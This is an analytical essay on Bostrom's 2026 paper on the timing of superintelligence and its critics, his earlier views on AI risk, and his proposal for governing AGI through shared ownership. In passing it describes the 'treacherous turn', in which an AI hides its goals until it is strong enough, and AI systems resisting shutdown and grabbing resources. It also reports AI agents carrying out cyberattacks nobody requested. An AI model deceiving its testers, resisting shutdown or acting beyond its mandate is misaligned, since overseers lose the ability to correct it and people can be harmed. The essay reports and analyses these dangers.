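Bostrom then lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If campaigners failed and no disaster followed, people might not listen to them again. Work could move to less scrupulous countries, secret programmes or the military. Campaigning could also radicalise some people and provoke AI companies into playing down the danger. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap forward dangerously when the pause ended. Enforcing a pause could require something close to a totalitarian state, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

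He compares three types of pause:

- **A leading developer uses up its lead.** It spends the time on extra precautions while staying ahead. Bostrom likes this type best because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up.
- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This could last longer, but brings more danger of bureaucracy, military exemptions and a halt that outlives its purpose.
- **Countries agree on a prohibition.** With strict verification it might prevent a shift to military projects, but it is the likeliest to become permanent. Without strict verification, the least cooperative states would carry on.

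Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign might still attract money to safety research. He gives no probabilities for any of the harms, and one LessWrong commenter complained that most of them describe unsuccessful pauses rather than reasons against a successful one. He also says the leading companies are only a few months ahead of each other, so the type of pause he prefers would usually be shorter than the 1.3 years he calculates for a 50 per cent risk in his own model. A longer pause would need government involvement, or at least an agreement between rivals.

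### Whose interests, and which ones

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and answered critics there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected that the paper's ethical premise decides its answer, because people should obviously gamble heavily on AI if only those now living matter and only AI can save them from death. He compared the premise to the outlook of a sociopath willing to kill others to survive, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way might have gambled humanity away on faint hopes of immortality.

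Bostrom replied that the title states the restriction, and that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", where decisions are based on several ethical theories. He added that governments care much more about present citizens than about people in future millennia. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

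Bostrom is entitled to work out the consequences of a theory he doesn't fully accept, as philosophers often do, but he sometimes leaves out the assumption his argument depends on. In his conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. The commenter who found the misprint showed how much this assumption matters. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, a purely self-interested population should wait eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, leaving them an expected 1,008 more years, they could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

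Jan Kulveit, who had run the Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, made an objection that doesn't depend on caring about unborn people for their own sake. He argued that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for children favours waiting while love for parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI could explain the world better to people, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

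That last reply is weak. A living person's wish for humanity to continue is an interest of an existing person, so it belongs in the calculation even on the paper's own terms. One defender of the paper doubted that the wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. If the wish is weak, including it would change little, but Bostrom would need to show that.

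### Other ways to live longer, and worse ways to fail

DaystarEld, another commenter, asked why Bostrom never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does model that case. In the five-year scenario with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to the post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. But his main results assume no such breakthrough. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, suggested cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as a safer gamble on a long life. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer, but said that few people choose cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. He still gave no probability for a breakthrough. DaystarEld's objection also holds on the paper's own terms, because with even a modest chance of a breakthrough,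 people alive now would lose less by waiting.

cousin_it noted that a launch could leave people worse off than dead, for instance if a few powerful people controlled the AI and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models treat a failed launch as death and nothing worse. He observes that a misaligned AI might spare some people and suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100 per cent, but this follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

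### The charge of accelerationism

The 97 per cent figure was also criticised. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also represent the share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then approve of killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that it ignores fairness and risk aversion. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. These are reasonable points, but his table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". Kulveit predicted that people would quote the slogan and the surgery comparison as general support for speed and forget the conditions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying "on message".

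Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, goes further in *Full speed ahead!* and accuses him of accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. The charge is partly fair, because the paper favours reaching AGI quickly. But Bostrom says it implies no particular policy by itself, and he combines speed with a pause that grows longer as the risk rises.

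Some readers welcomed the argument for speed. One LessWrong commenter wrote that delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of living people, and that the community tends not to take this harm seriously. But he admitted that his own case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, whereas in Bostrom's models launching is often the best choice at a risk of around 20 per cent.

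Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can weigh the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. But whoever launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's life, not just their own as a patient does. Bostrom himself holds that the old and the sick should want an earlier date than the young and healthy, so even people who cared only about themselves would need a way to decide whose date to use.

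## What Bostrom has said about AI risk and AI policy, 2003 to 2026

Some readers thought the timing paper showed that Bostrom had changed his mind. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* calls it "a striking evolution in his thinking" after the caution of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says that each paper examines one question under one set of assumptions, so he can defend speed in one and caution in another without contradicting himself. His earlier work supports this account on some points but not all.

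### The case for caution in 2003 and 2014

Bostrom opens "Astronomical Waste" (2003) by estimating what humanity loses by delaying space colonisation. Stars are giving off energy that could support people. If a future civilisation used the energy of our local supercluster of galaxies to run simulated human minds, a century's delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay.

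Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

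He then considers the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could expect to live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, each person would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would not override every other concern. If some people now alive might live that long, perhaps because of advances in life extension, they would have an enormous amount to gain, and speed would matter as well as safety. The 2026 paper works out this second case in detail, starting from the same 40 years.

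*Superintelligence* (2014) explains why the danger from AI might be large. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its aim, it would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, including those that people need to live. A system that improved itself quickly might become powerful enough to take control of the world before anyone could respond. Testing might not reveal bad goals, because a weak AI that had them would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

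He concludes that people need to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one. Near the end of the book he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. But he doesn't recommend giving up the technology. He closes by giving priority to reducing existential risk and putting civilisation on course for a "compassionate and jubilant use" of its cosmic resources. He also points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as asteroids, and that the risk from these accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable to them. In his surgery analogy of 2026, he applies similar reasoning to ordinary deaths.

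Bostrom still considered the case for speed in two papers published after the book. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he writes that the long-term merits of openness may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or all future ones. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), which he wrote with Dafoe and Flynn, lists "expeditious progress" as well as safety among the goals of a good long-term AI policy.

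### Interviews from 2023 to 2026

By 2023 AI risk had become a mainstream concern, and Bostrom began to worry about an overreaction. In an interview that November with the British website UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he thought all the paths to a really great future eventually led through it. He still considered the transition to advanced AI dangerous and welcomed the new attention to its risks after decades of neglect. But he thought a lasting ban or stigma, though still unlikely, had become more likely over the previous year.

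The worry follows from his definition of existential risk, which doesn't require anyone to die. His 2002 paper introducing the concept already listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress as one such risk. Until 2023, though, hardly anyone was proposing to stop AI, so he had little reason to emphasize it.

While promoting *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom again described never developing superintelligence as a risk. A machine-made summary of his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published by Summify, lists it alongside failed alignment. Some people already suspected that he had changed his views. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in July 2024, the NonZero Newsletter titled one segment "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?"

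Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?*, a summary of an interview from June 2024, reports that Bostrom named three concerns about AI: alignment, the use of AI for war or oppression, and the treatment of digital minds. He repeated these to the London *Standard* in September 2025 and added a fourth, that our superintelligence should get along with any others that exist. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports the *Standard* interview and says Bostrom has "changed his tune somewhat", because he now regards AGI as inevitable and isn't necessarily against it. This is weak evidence of a change, since he hadn't opposed AGI in 2014 either.

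Bostrom raises the fourth danger in his 2024 working paper "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", where he suggests that the universe may already have norms, based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host". The host might consist of superintelligences built by other civilisations, or of whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. Humanity would then be a newcomer with reason to respect those norms, and an AI that served only human interests might violate them. The host might also want us to build superintelligence, which could understand and follow its norms better than people can, so a long delay could also be wrong. All this is extremely speculative, and one could equally imagine a host that would prefer newcomers to wait until they could build superintelligence safely.

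In May 2026 Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom for the *WIRED* article *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*. Levy wrongly introduces him as the head of FHI, which had closed two years earlier. He also says the timing paper accepts a "small chance" of annihilation, when it often accepts a large one. Asked what had changed, Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about AI was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong". Levy objected that extinction would also prevent all future births. Bostrom replied that he had obviously been very concerned about that, but otherwise repeated his answer from LessWrong, that this paper addressed a narrower question.

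He also said he wrote the paper partly because he had been "irked" by "doomers" who accuse AI developers of planning to kill them and their children. That motive makes the paper harder to read as a purely academic exercise.

In November 2026 he appeared on the podcast of a16z, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has long argued for fast AI development. Bostrom supported having the option to slow down for safety but worried that a halt could become permanent. He denied that his underlying view of the risk had changed.

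Two months earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown himself. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, then agreements between companies in democracies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian states. He insists that pacing does not mean halting. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by that summer, likewise asks for tools that would give society the option to slow down.

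Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He considers current models a "gold mine", and believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's case for pausing once AGI exists similarly depends on learning from the real system. But Amodei wants to slow the approach to AGI, while Bostrom's modelling supports getting there quickly.

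Others want to go much further than either of them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to make time for an international agreement. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If safety work is that slow, Bostrom's models often favour an early launch, but someone who also cares about future generations has a reason to wait for as long as the work takes. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the campaigners therefore comes from whose lives they count, and it could remain even if they agreed entirely about the danger.

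### Open Global Investment

Levy doubted that a country as unequal as the United States would share AI's benefits with everyone, and Bostrom conceded that Levy might be right. Bostrom had addressed part of that problem a year earlier. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under government safety rules while people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

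His fullest example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", listed on the stock market. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Other shares would carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company might sell these only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The American government could still block unsafe products, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met its standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

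Investors would need a reason to believe that promise. Bostrom suggests treaties, and data centres spread over several countries so that no government could seize them all. He also considers giving a group of countries cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages, so no single country could switch them off, but a large majority could. He relies most on self-interest. If politicians and wealthy people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. Foreign rivals would also gain from the company's success, which might make them a little less desperate to beat it.

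He compares the plan with three other proposals, each named after a historical project.

| Model | Who would own the project | Bostrom's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb | The US government | It excludes 95.8% of the world's people, needs huge public funding and could concentrate power in the security state |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | A group of governments | It would be slow to set up, might not keep up with companies and would struggle to keep secrets |
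| Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite network | Governments, with votes based largely on investment and use | It leaves out private investors, whose stakes would discourage a seizure |

Bostrom also argues that his model would be less unequal than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. But that estimate covers shares in general, and founders and early investors own much of the leading AI companies. Shares with 1,000 votes each would concentrate control further, so AGI Corp could easily be more unequal than he estimates.

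Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Competition usually benefits customers, but a company with rivals close behind risks being overtaken if it stops to test its safeguards. If misaligned superintelligence is the main danger, he writes, the government might license a single company and suppress or merge the others. This would give that company the long lead that his favoured type of pause requires, but would also make it an extraordinarily powerful monopoly.

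Bostrom holds the proposal tentatively. In his preface to the LessWrong version, he calls it "basically the status quo", or more exactly an ideal that the status quo partly approximates, and says he developed it so people could compare it with other options. He means it for the period before full superintelligence, and expects governance to need fundamental changes after that. Its main practical use may be as an argument against nationalisation.

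Critics objected that the plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors who had, in their view, made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. He said governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above a trillion dollars, as long as the rates stayed well below 100 per cent.

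A more serious difficulty is that the government would both back the companies' efforts to create AGI and enforce safety rules, as Algon (2025) summarises the plan in *Open Global Investment*. Bostrom sees a safeguard in giving both the company and the government the power to veto a dangerous step, whereas in a state project only the government could. But two vetoes are little help if both parties want to go ahead. The influential shareholders who protected the company from expropriation would lose money whenever a regulator halted its work, and they could lobby against that too. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit when the technology could affect their own lives, but he gives no reason to think this would usually outweigh their financial interest.

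He is more open about the plan's other limits. China might well continue its own projects even if it owned shares in AGI Corp, because the United States could still refuse to sell it the most advanced systems. Ordinary regulation would also be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Officials might then have to work inside the company, and shareholders would need further guarantees against a creeping takeover.

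### Whether his view has changed

There is little sign that Bostrom now thinks AI is less dangerous. Any change in his view is hard to measure, because he doesn't commit to a probability of catastrophe in either *Superintelligence* or the timing paper. The closest baseline is from 2002, when he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25 per cent. In the timing paper, he considers starting risks from low to almost certain without endorsing one. He told Levy that developing AI could be "quite risky".

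Bostrom seems more hopeful about testing than he was in 2014, when he warned that a misaligned AI might pass its tests by hiding its goals. In 2026 he counts on a safety windfall from testing a finished AGI. The two positions are compatible if researchers find ways to detect such deception, for example by examining a system's internal workings as well as its behavior. But his 2014 argument is a reason to doubt that they will.

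Bostrom's ethical emphasis has moved from future generations to people now alive, though he has distinguished the interests of the two groups since 2003 and says he doesn't accept the person-affecting view as the whole truth. His own reading of this change is better than his critics', but Häggström's complaint about the order of publication has some merit, since governments and companies were already deciding how fast to develop AI.

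Bostrom's practical advice has changed most clearly. In 2014 he urged people to solve the control problem first and to hold back dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones. By 2025 he was defending something close to the existing race between companies, with better safeguards, and in 2026 he favoured reaching AGI soon. This is partly because the debate changed. When he wrote *Superintelligence*, few people worked on alignment and a ban was hardly a realistic option. Someone who fears both recklessness and permanent stagnation will sensibly warn against whichever danger looks more neglected.

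That defence holds only if stagnation is a substantial risk. "Astronomical Waste" implies that launching at a risk of about 20 per cent, which is often optimal in his 2026 models, would be far too early if a few more decades could make the launch safer. It might not be too early if waiting could mean never launching, because on the impersonal view never building superintelligence could waste nearly as much of the future as extinction would. A pause that cut the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent stagnation by the same amount would gain almost nothing. Bostrom has not estimated how likely a pause is to become permanent.
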